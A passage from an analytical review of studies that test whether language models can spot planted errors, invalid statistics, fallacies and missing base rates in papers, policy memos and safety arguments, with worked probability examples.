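This left 713 altered papers with one planted error each. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model. One paper is about reviewers who collude to review each other's work. In the original, a reviewer's bid for a paper doubled the score that matched them to it, but in the altered version a bid adds only 0.1. For a typical paper, the score with a bid falls from 0.52 to 0.36, which is probably too low to explain the finding that colluders got up to 30% of the papers they wanted. The conclusion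 no longer follows from the method, so this error is much more like an unsupported conclusion than a typo would be.

Five models then read the altered papers and returned up to ten passages that they thought contained serious errors, with the most serious first.

| | Error in the first passage | In the first three | In the first ten | Average passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
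| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT 5 and DeepSeek lead in the third column partly because they returned more passages. The models are much closer when only the first three passages count.

These rates would be higher on ordinary errors, because the filtering removed the easy ones. Only 5% of the errors that GPT 5 wrote passed the filter. But the scoring was generous, since a model only had to return a passage connected with the error, without correctly explaining what was wrong. In the collusion paper, the accepted passages included sentences that merely state the 30% result, so a model could have scored by objecting to that result for an unrelated reason.

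GPT 5 also found 31% of the errors it had planted, even though the filter had left only those that GPT 5 missed the first time. The scoring was looser the second time, and the model read a PDF instead of the source file, but the result still suggests asking for a second review is worthwhile.

Xi and colleagues didn't test clean copies, so they couldn't measure a false-alarm rate. The table allows a rough estimate of how many passages a reader would have to check. If each success came from a single passage, about one in 22 of the passages GPT 5 returned pointed to the planted error. Some of the others may have pointed to real weaknesses that the conference's reviewers missed.

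The models that planted the 713 errors classified about half of them as faulty assumptions, a quarter as errors in an algorithm or proof, and 14% as incorrect or incomplete analysis. None of the categories is specific to causal overreach or base-rate neglect.

### Overreach and slips in the same audit

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested newer models and did include clean copies. They made three altered versions of each of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Each altered version contained four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one "general" error. The 357 errors were subtle, clear or blatant. Twelve systems reviewed the papers, although one reviewed only the astrophysics set.

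The table shows the percentage of errors that the main systems found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. The short prompt was only a request for a referee report, while the detailed one was nearly 6,000 words long and described what to check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run programs and download papers. Skepthical is a system the researchers built from several models.

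| | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
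| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

The detailed prompt helped every model except GPT-5.5 on astrophysics. A 471-word prompt that told the model which kinds of error to look for, with brief examples, gave most of the improvement. Liu and Shah found something similar in 2023, when they tested GPT-4 on 13 papers they had altered by hand. It did poorly when they asked it to review a paper and better when they asked it to find errors.

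A high total says little about overreach, because many of the planted errors were slips. These are some of the examples that Zubeldia and colleagues print:

| What changed | Type and severity | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| A paper about one kind of black-hole system now claims its result holds for "all classes" of such systems. | General, blatant | Unsupported conclusion |
| A cited result loses the words "for several leptonic channels" and now seems to cover every case. | Citation, clear | Unsupported conclusion |
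| A sentence relies on preliminary checks that appear nowhere in the paper. | General, clear | Missing evidence |
| "Effect" becomes "affect". | General, subtle | Slip |
| −1.5 becomes −5.1 in the abstract. | Number, clear | Slip |
| A plus sign in a formula becomes a minus sign. | Mathematics, subtle | Slip |

There are no separate detection rates for these kinds of error, but the rates by severity give some indication. Averaged over the systems that found more than a handful of errors, reviews caught 69% of the blatant general errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. These include the sweeping claims and abstracts that contradict the paper. For clear citation errors, about half of which may have been overgeneralisations, the rates were only 13% and 31%.

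The subtle general errors were easier to find than the clear ones because the subtle ones were mostly typos, while the clear ones included missing evidence. In machine learning, reviews caught 71% of the subtle errors and 45% of the clear ones. A model that corrects a draft's spelling may therefore overlook an unsupported claim.

A reviewer often has to read a source to notice that a paper overstates it. Skepthical always downloads the cited papers that it checks, and it found far more citation errors in astrophysics than any other system. Claude Code could also have downloaded them, but its records show that it never did so in its astrophysics reviews. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature. Supplying the source should therefore help a model check a claim against it, although Glockner and colleagues' results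 suggest that this won't be enough by itself.

None of the printed examples removes a base rate or comparison group that a conclusion needs. Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls and the adequacy of experiments out of the benchmark because there is often no agreed answer to check against. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover the central omission in the job-coaching argument.

### Reviews of the clean copies

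The audit's results on the clean copies look reassuring. In astrophysics, less than 9% of each system's objections were false, except for two small open models that also found almost no errors. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for most systems, but between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with the detailed prompt.

This "false-positive rate" is the share of objections that were wrong, whereas the false-alarm rate in earlier sections is the share of sound passages that drew an objection. The two can move in opposite directions. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 objections to the clean machine-learning papers, of which 12 were false. With the detailed prompt it made 69, of which 9 were false. The false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%, even though the number of false objections fell.

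The low rates also depend on what counts as false. An objection counted against a system only if automated judges considered it clearly wrong, and an earlier step had removed objections that were tentative or open to interpretation. A correct complaint about a typo counted in a system's favour. The judges often disagreed about general objections (their verdicts correlated at 0.32 to 0.58), and no person checked this part of the scoring. The rates therefore show that most of the definite objections were defensible, but not that they were worth an author's time.

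Mathematical objections were much less reliable than general ones. Across the main systems, the judges considered 30% of mathematical objections false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

### Criticism of every valid claim

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found much less restraint when they asked models to review a single statistical claim. All six models criticised every valid claim as well as the invalid ones. The criticism may have been fair, since most short claims leave out something a reviewer could ask about. But if a model always objects, its objection doesn't help distinguish invalid claims from valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

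*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) has the same problem. It tests models on a real error in a published paper, which reported 99% accuracy for a gesture-recognition system using recordings of six people. Varga argues that recordings of the same people were in both the training and test data, so the result didn't show that the system would work for anyone else. All six models agreed. They are probably right, but Varga asked them whether the results were free from this particular fault, and gives no sound paper for comparison.

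Pradhan and Goley wrote claims for three fields, then made the statistics in each claim invalid by changing only a few characters. A 95% confidence interval is a range that reflects the uncertainty in an estimate. A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed.

| Field | Valid version | Altered version | Why the altered version is wrong | Reviews that identified the flaw |
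|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Confidence interval of 72–78% from 2,400 accounts | 74.97–75.03% | Far too narrow for the sample | 95–100% |
| Marketing | p = 0.006 from 14 regions | p = 0.00003 | There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions in half, so p can't be below about 0.0003 | 0–23% |
| Public health | Correlation of 0.71 | 0.97 | Errors in the measurements should limit it to about 0.75 | 20–97% |

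The first flaw is the plainest. For a simple random sample, an interval that narrow would require

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.0003² ≈ 8 million accounts.

The other two are less certain. The limit in the marketing case applies only if the analyst calculated p by comparing all the possible splits, which isn't stated in the claim. In the public health case, Pradhan and Goley cite published correlations of up to 0.87, so 0.75 can't be a strict limit.

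### The same claims among conflicting sources

Pradhan and Goley then put each claim into a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. The model's job was to give its best estimate. They measured how far one source, the analyst, pulled the estimate away from the others:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

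An influence score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and a score of 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. In one example, the analyst reports that a company keeps 49% of its customers, while the other sources average about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's very narrow confidence interval "suspicious" but still gave the analysis significant weight and estimated 52–55%, which is an influence score of 0.82 to 0.91.

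Describing a plausible method gave the analyst considerable influence over the models even without statistics, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much as adding valid ones. For example, if valid statistics raised the influence from 0.40 to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.55. Impressive jargon about an unsuitable method had little effect, so technical language alone was not enough to influence the models much.

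Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect false statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. The 74% is an average over all three fields, however, and most of the models could hardly ever detect the marketing flaw in the first place. Their appendix gives a related measure for each field, the analyst's share of the total influence of all four sources. Averaged over the six models, the shares were:

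| | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Marketing | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Public health | 65% | 74% | 79% |

In venture capital, where the flaw was easiest to spot, the models gave impossible statistics much less weight than valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them no weight, as a careful reader would. The public health results better support Pradhan and Goley's conclusion. Most of the models usually identified the public health flaw in a single claim, but in the chat they gave the invalid statistic more weight than the valid one.

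The models' written reasoning supports this. The five models whose reasoning was available questioned the impossible statistic there in 12% to 29% of the venture capital chats and in less than 7% of the others. When the Claude models raised a doubt in the venture capital chats, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. Chang had seen models do much the same with causal claims, naming a confounder and then accepting the conclusion.

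Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of two open models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from that activity. When the models reviewed a claim by itself, the probes distinguished valid from invalid statistics well, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. This suggests that the models often didn't check the numbers in the chat, though these probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

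### A checklist of the exact tests

Pradhan and Goley next tried to restore the models' scepticism with prompts. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. The most explicit prompt was a checklist that named the relevant tests, such as the width of confidence intervals and the lower limit on p-values. A real user would rarely know which tests to name. The table shows the analyst's influence on the 0-to-1 scale, before and after the checklist.

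| | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

The checklist reduced the first three models' trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley call this "blanket skepticism" and conclude that no prompt made any model selective.

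Their own figures don't really support that description. The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models, so it made them somewhat better at telling the two apart. GPT-5.4 lost only 0.04 of its trust in the valid statistics and 0.22 of its trust in the impossible ones. Trust in valid statistics rose for the three models at the bottom of the table. But the checklist also made two models discount a lot of sound evidence.

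### How often an objection is right

An editor weighing a model's objection needs to know the model's precision, which depends on how common errors are in the draft.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 passages, of which 100 contain an error. It flags 80% of the flawed passages and 30% of the sound ones. Then it flags 80 flawed passages and 270 sound ones, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(error | flag) = 0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%

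So more than three quarters of the flags are wrong, even though the model catches most of the errors. An editor who assumes that a flagged passage is probably flawed neglects the base rate.

The 30% false-alarm rate is invented, but rates in earlier tests ranged from 0% to 60% for valid causal claims. They were even higher when models looked for fallacies in correct science claims. The next table keeps the detection rate at 80% and shows how precision changes with the other two numbers.

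| Passages with an error | 30% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 23% | 47% | 64% | 90% |
| 5% | 12% | 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 14% | 45% |

The fewer errors a draft contains, the less likely a model's flag is to be correct. If 1% of passages in a carefully edited report contain an error, a model that wrongly flags only 5% of sound passages will still be wrong in about six out of seven of its flags.

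Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching the remaining errors. In the original example, catching every error would raise precision only from 23% to 27%, but cutting false alarms from 30% to 10% would raise it to 47%. An editor could try to reduce false alarms by having a second model review the same passages and acting only when both object. If the second model had the same rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, precision would rise to 44%, but the pair would catch only 64% of the errors. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because models are likely to misjudge some of the same passages.

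Flags can still be useful when most of them are wrong. Checking 350 passages to find 80 errors is less work than checking all 1,000, if each objection is specific enough to check quickly. A reader can verify "the interval is too narrow for 2,400 accounts" in a minute, but might need an afternoon for "the evidence may be weak".

### What human reviewers criticise

Human reviewers also miss errors and make bad objections, so models should be compared with them as well as with a perfect reviewer. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compares what people and models criticise in 11,560 papers submitted to a 2025 machine-learning conference. The papers had 46,748 human reviews, and Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model from Google, wrote one more review of each paper. A model then sorted the individual criticisms and questions by type.

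| | Human reviews | Gemma's reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses listed per review | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Questions asked per review | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Weaknesses that concern ideas, interpretation or limitations | 45.1% | 37.9% |
| How fully each weakness is argued (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.75 |

An objection to an overreaching conclusion would usually belong in the third row. Human reviewers devoted a larger share of their criticism to weaknesses in that row, while Gemma concentrated more on procedures. But Gemma listed so many weaknesses that its average review still contained about five of this kind, compared with three in a human review. In their questions, human reviewers more often suggested a specific improvement, while Gemma more often asked how something worked or how parts of the paper fitted together.

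Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the criticisms were correct, so Gemma's longer lists could contain more real problems, more false alarms or both. The score for argument is also not very reliable, because the model that wrote the reviews also sorted the criticisms in the main analysis, and its judgement of whether a criticism included reasoning agreed only weakly with a person's (kappa 0.31). But most of the main differences reappeared when the researchers used another model for the writing, the sorting or both.

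For 600 of the papers, the researchers also prompted Gemma to concentrate on what expert reviewers care about, including whether the evidence supports the claims. The share of criticisms about ideas, interpretation or limitations rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%. The score for argument rose from 1.77 to 2.96, far above the human level of 1.58. The prompt changed how thoroughly Gemma argued its criticisms much more than it changed what Gemma criticised. Writers may find a mistaken objection harder to dismiss when it comes with a detailed argument.

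## Transfer to policy and safety arguments

Someone who asks a model to criticise a policy memo or a safety argument is relying on transfer, which is how well an ability shown on one kind of text holds on another. Good results on textbook fallacies might not carry over, because a real memo can differ from them in four ways:

- It covers a new topic, so familiar examples are less help.
- It is longer, and most of it is sound.
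- Its error may be one that the model's training or prompt never described.
- It has no agreed answer key, so someone has to judge each objection on its merits.

Most of the tests that move from one collection to another change the topic and leave the other conditions largely alone.

### From quiz questions to climate news

*Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022) introduced LOGIC, most of whose examples come from student quiz websites, and LogicClimate, a second collection drawn from climate news to test transfer. Annotators read each news article and marked its fallacies using the same 13 labels as in LOGIC. In one example of false causality, the writer cites a fall of more than 98% in United States deaths from extreme weather over a century and concludes that global warming saves lives.

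The best model in the study, a small one trained on LOGIC, reached an F1 of 0.59 on new LOGIC examples but 0.27 on the climate examples. Further training on climate examples raised the climate score only to 0.29, so the unfamiliar topic can't fully explain the drop.

Part of the drop comes from a different mix of fallacies. "Intentional fallacy", a loose category that includes treating a lack of proof as disproof, makes up 6% of LOGIC and 26% of LogicClimate, and the model already did poorly on it. If the model had kept its LOGIC score on every fallacy, the new mix would have lowered its average from about 0.55 to 0.47, roughly a quarter of the actual drop. Missing context may explain some of the rest, since the annotators read whole articles but the model received only the sentence containing the fallacy. The climate examples are only slightly longer than LOGIC's, averaging 36 tokens (words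 or parts of words) against 29, so this was not a test of longer texts.

*Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drop in larger models on a simpler task. The models only had to say whether a statement was fallacious, and half of the statements were sound. The paper also tested a method in which the model translates the statement into formal logic and a separate program checks whether the conclusion must follow.

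| | Detection rate, LOGIC | Detection rate, LogicClimate | F1, LOGIC | F1, LogicClimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 42% | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 98% | 56% | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o with the logic program | 82% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The logic program's apparent success at transfer comes partly from rejecting more statements of every kind, including sound ones. The published precision figures imply that it rejected 26% of the sound statements in the LOGIC test and 20% in the climate test, compared with 4% and 2% for GPT-4o alone. One of these statements was that two dogs are fighting in a field and are therefore outside. The program called this a fallacy because it had failed to add the fact that fields are outdoors. A standard that accepts only conclusions that must follow from their premises would also reject most good arguments from evidence, including one based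 on a randomised trial of job coaching.

### Whether the models had seen the examples

Lalwani and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may have included LOGIC's examples and labels, because the examples come from public websites. Such contamination inflates scores because a model can recall an answer without working it out.

Recall of the labels probably isn't the main explanation. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, found that GPT-4o chose the correct label from LOGIC's 13 only 63% of the time when given just the label names. A model that had memorised the quiz answers should have done much better.

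Familiarity with this kind of text may matter more. LOGIC's examples look like textbook fallacies, whereas the sound statements in Lalwani and colleagues' test describe everyday scenes, such as a boy doing a skateboarding trick. A model could separate the two groups by style without judging the reasoning. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) also reports near-perfect detection on LOGIC, with F1 scores of at least 0.98 for most of its methods. Its results were much weaker when the task was to name the fallacies in LogicClimate.

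The climate test has the same weakness. LogicClimate contains no sound arguments, so *CoCoLoFa* (2024) reports only detection rates for it and for LOGIC. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate of 2% was therefore measured on sentences about dogs and skateboards, and its rate on sound arguments about climate policy could be much higher.

### Reasoning patterns taken from LOGIC

Papadopulos and colleagues tried to extract patterns from LOGIC that would work elsewhere. They used one model to generate explanations of why each training example was fallacious, then used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn the examples and explanations into a few general patterns for each fallacy. One pattern for false cause describes presenting a correlated event as proof of causation while ignoring other plausible causes.

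The researchers then gave o4-mini these patterns along with comments from Reddit and extracts from US presidential debates. They compared the results with those from two simpler prompts, one listing only the names of the fallacies and one adding standard logical forms from a website. The table shows how often the model chose the right label.

| | LOGIC | Reddit | Presidential debates |
|---|---|---|---|
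| Names only | 61.7% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| Logical forms from a website | 63.2% | 84.7% | 70.7% |
| Patterns from LOGIC | 72.2% | 84.7% | 65.5% |

These figures give little support to Papadopulos and colleagues' conclusion that the patterns generalise effectively across domains. The patterns beat the website's forms by nine points on LOGIC, tied with them on Reddit, and did worse on the debates. The Reddit test has only 105 comments, so the gain from 82.8% to 84.7% amounts to two comments.

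Accuracy is also a poor measure on the debates, because a program that always answered "emotional language" would be right on 62.5% of the examples. When every label counts equally, the patterns raised the average F1 from 0.51 with names alone to 0.56, but the website's forms raised it to 0.60. The patterns may reflect how LOGIC's builders use their labels as much as how the fallacies work. Neither new collection required the model to recognise an error outside the list it was given.

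### Training on argument reconstruction

A model that could state an argument's hidden premises might find faults that aren't on any list of fallacies. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this. They gathered 3,175 arguments from sources such as debating handbooks, a *New York Times* debate column and other language models, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite each one as a list of premises and a conclusion. On average, the writer had left about 41% of an argument's premises unstated.

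The researchers then trained the models on seven other tasks, which included rating the quality of arguments, choosing an unstated premise and answering legal questions. An 8-billion-parameter model that learned reconstruction first scored higher on all seven than one trained on those tasks alone, by an average of 2.4 points. Almost half of the total gain came from the legal questions. That gain may not be dependable, because a smaller chat model that learned reconstruction without further training fell from 65.4 to 61.8 on the legal questions, though it improved on five of the other six tasks.

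These tasks differ from reconstruction in form, but their arguments are mostly short (only about 11% are longer than 290 words) and free of fallacies. Ryu and colleagues left fallacious arguments out of the training data because including them lowered the scores. The results suggest that reconstruction helps models assess reasonable arguments, but don't show whether it helps them detect fallacious ones.

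A reconstruction can also supply an argument's missing premise without showing why that premise is false. Ryu and colleagues' method makes an argument from evidence formally valid by adding the premise that if the evidence is true, so is the conclusion. For the insurance argument, this premise would be that if the tool's two figures are correct, a flagged claim is almost certainly fraud. The premise is false, but it doesn't mention how common fraud is, as the fallacious premise required by Missci's format would.

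### Critical questions

Argumentation theorists have a way to criticize an argument without naming a fallacy. They sort everyday arguments into types, called schemes, and test each type with a standard set of critical questions. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) illustrates this with an argument from a US election debate that people are pouring into the country and Americans are losing their jobs as a result. The questions for an argument from cause to effect are how strong the general link is and whether other factors are involved. Someone who asked the same questions about job coaching would soon look for differences between the people who enrolled and those who didn't.

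In 2024, Calvo Figueras and Agerri had two small models write such questions, and only 28% of the 495 results were both relevant and valid. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), they tested 11 stronger models on real arguments. Their collection has 220 paragraph-length passages from election debates, a BBC radio programme, Reddit and online comments about airline policy. Of these sources, the airline comments, which supply 83 passages, are the closest to ordinary policy writing.

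Journalists and fact-checkers rated a set of reference questions for each passage, counting a question as useful if its answer could challenge one of the passage's arguments. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.54). The models wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages, and automated methods gave each new question the rating of the reference question it matched. To limit contamination, the researchers did not publish the test passages' reference questions.

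Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about 57% of its questions rated useful on average, and the lowest rate for any model was 42%. These figures are probably too low, because a question that matched no reference counted as not useful. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition on the same data. The team's three submissions scored between 36% and 50% under automatic evaluation, but the best one scored 67.6% when people rated its questions.

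Some of the questions were formulaic. About half of the two Qwen models' questions followed one of two templates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked what evidence supports a particular claim. That is a reasonable question for many arguments, but the insurance writer could answer it with the tool's correct figures and still leave out the base rate.

The models were much worse at choosing good questions than at writing them. In one of Favero and colleagues' experiments, a small model wrote eight questions per passage and a second small model picked three. Of the questions it picked, 59.3% were useful, compared with 55.9% for a random choice and 93.5% for a perfect one. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to rate questions without references to compare them with, the models' agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1. Newer models may choose better, but writers would still do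 well to ask for a long list and choose from it themselves.

### Trained critics

Developers can also train a model to write criticism. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did without help.

The flaws included important omissions, which a critic can find by comparing the summary with the original. A missing base rate is often absent from the source too, so this comparison often wouldn't reveal it. A count of extra flaws also doesn't show how much time people spent on mistaken criticism.

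Later researchers had two models debate in front of a judge, or trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Recchia and colleagues point out that most of this work measured whether the judge reached the right verdict, and much less checked whether the judge found the actual error. They also warn that debate could reward the answer that is easiest to defend over the most accurate one.

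One group of datasets contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the errors in the others. On some of the tasks, experts did better than the best models tested in early 2025. Checking whether a model finds the marked errors is a stricter test of criticism than asking it only whether a solution is correct. However, these questions have answers that experts can verify, and many policy questions do not.

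### Causal claims in climate debates

LogicClimate and the airline comments are close to policy writing in subject, but both consist of short extracts. A regulatory analysis or an argument about AI risk may run to many pages and combine measurements, forecasts and value judgements. Experts may also disagree about whether its conclusion follows.

Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, provide some evidence on how models treat causal claims from public debate. They took 276 cause-effect pairs, such as deforestation and soil nutrient loss, from discussions on Reddit and X. Nine models then listed the steps that might lead from each cause to its effect, producing 16,230 chains.

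When asked about individual links in these chains, the models usually confirmed that one step caused the next. Human evaluators found the chains coherent, but Allein and colleagues conclude that the models judged causation mainly by association. The researchers chose texts probably too recent for most of the models to have seen in training, so memory of the discussions is unlikely to explain the results.

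The prompts presented each causal claim as true, so the experiment didn't test whether models would criticize the claims. The results do suggest a risk in using a model to develop a policy argument. If the columnist asks how coaching raises employment, a model can easily explain that better applications lead to more interviews and then to more jobs. That explanation would sound just as plausible if coaching had no effect. Asking what else could explain the difference in employment is safer, particularly when the writer also wants advice. In Okumura's experiment, models raised causal doubts much less often when the writer also wanted advice, and this drop occurred mostly when the prompt omitted the data.

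### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as aviation and medicine often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which links an overall claim to evidence through smaller claims. Safety cases are a type of assurance case, a broader category that also covers properties such as security and reliability. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites one kind of safety case, for an air traffic control system, that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

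Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into prompts, had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models found some genuine problems, but they also invented details and sometimes wrote comments too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. They didn't measure how many known errors the models caught or how often the models flagged problems in sound cases, so a coherent and informative review could still have missed the most serious flaw.

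Safety engineers call an objection to a safety argument a defeater. A rebutting defeater argues for the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the original one. Pointing out a missing base rate is usually undercutting, because it shows that the evidence is insufficient but leaves open whether the system is safe.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how a team should handle defeaters for advanced AI systems. The team gathers evidence on each one and either refutes it or changes the argument or the system. The safety case is incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Language models could help by suggesting defeaters the team overlooked, and Yu and colleagues list this among the tasks researchers already use them for. But each mistaken suggestion adds work, because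 someone has to refute it.

Public test material is scarce. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of papers from 2004 to 2024 that often turned up partial assurance cases with no mention of defeaters. Even after the researchers added arguments of their own, they had only six safety arguments, from ten papers. Without a record of expert reviewers' objections, an evaluator has little to compare a model's objections against. Until more such records are public, evaluators can use arguments constructed to contain known errors.

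### Five incidents

Suppose a memo argues that AI agents are too dangerous for companies to use because five companies reported last year that an agent had deleted important data. The memo doesn't say how many companies had deployed agents. If each incident came from a different deployment, the rate could be very high or very low:

| Deployments | Share with a reported incident |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25% |
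| 500 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% |

The missing base rate is the share of deployments that lead to such an incident. A good critic would ask how many deployments there were and how long they ran. They would also ask whether companies were likely to notice and report every loss, because if they weren't, the shares in the table are too low.

A rate is still hard to interpret without a comparison. If agents deleted important data in 1% of deployments, but employees doing the same work did so in 2% of similar companies, replacing the agents with employees might lead to more data loss. The comparison would also help show whether the agents caused the losses, since some companies might have lost the data anyway.

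The critique should explain how the answers would affect support for the memo's conclusion. Incidents in a quarter of deployments would strongly support it, while incidents in one of every 10,000 would support it very little unless the losses were catastrophic. Five incidents in 20 deployments are alarming, so the critique should not dismiss five incidents as "a small sample". No objection would be needed if the memo had concluded only that agents can delete important data, since a single confirmed incident would show that.

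### A thousand uses without harm

In the opposite argument, a developer reports that people have used a system 1,000 times without harm and concludes that it is safe. Suppose that every use has the same probability of harm, *p*, and that the uses are independent. The probability of 1,000 uses without harm is then (1 − *p*)^1,000. To find the highest harm rate that the record allows at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

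(1 − *p*)^1,000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

So the harm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of uses without harm. At a million uses a year, that rate would mean about 3,000 harmful uses. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 300,000 uses without harm.

The 0.3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. Nor does the calculation mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%, because that depends on how common harmful systems are to begin with. Suppose that half of comparable systems never cause harm and the other half cause it once in every 1,000 uses on average. A harmful system would get through 1,000 uses without harm about 37% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives:

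P(harmful | no harm seen) = 0.5 × 0.37 / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 27%

If only 1% of comparable systems were harmful, the answer would be about 0.4%.

A good critic would ask what harm rate is acceptable, how often people will use the system, and whether the 1,000 uses resembled the expected ones, including attempts at misuse. A thousand runs of the same ten prompts would provide much less evidence than the calculation assumes, and so would a test in which nobody checked for delayed harm.

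The developer might add that the clean record proves the system's safety filter works. That would be causal overreach, because the system might have caused no harm in those 1,000 uses even without the filter. The critique should include a request for results from similar uses with the filter turned off, in a setting where any harm would be contained.

Neither the memo nor the developer's original claim contains an obviously suspicious word, so a model that relies on surface cues, as the models in Fettach and De Bie's study appeared to, would have little to detect. The two arguments are also a useful pair for testing a model because they reach opposite conclusions about AI. A model that flags only one of them may be responding to its conclusion rather than to the missing figures.
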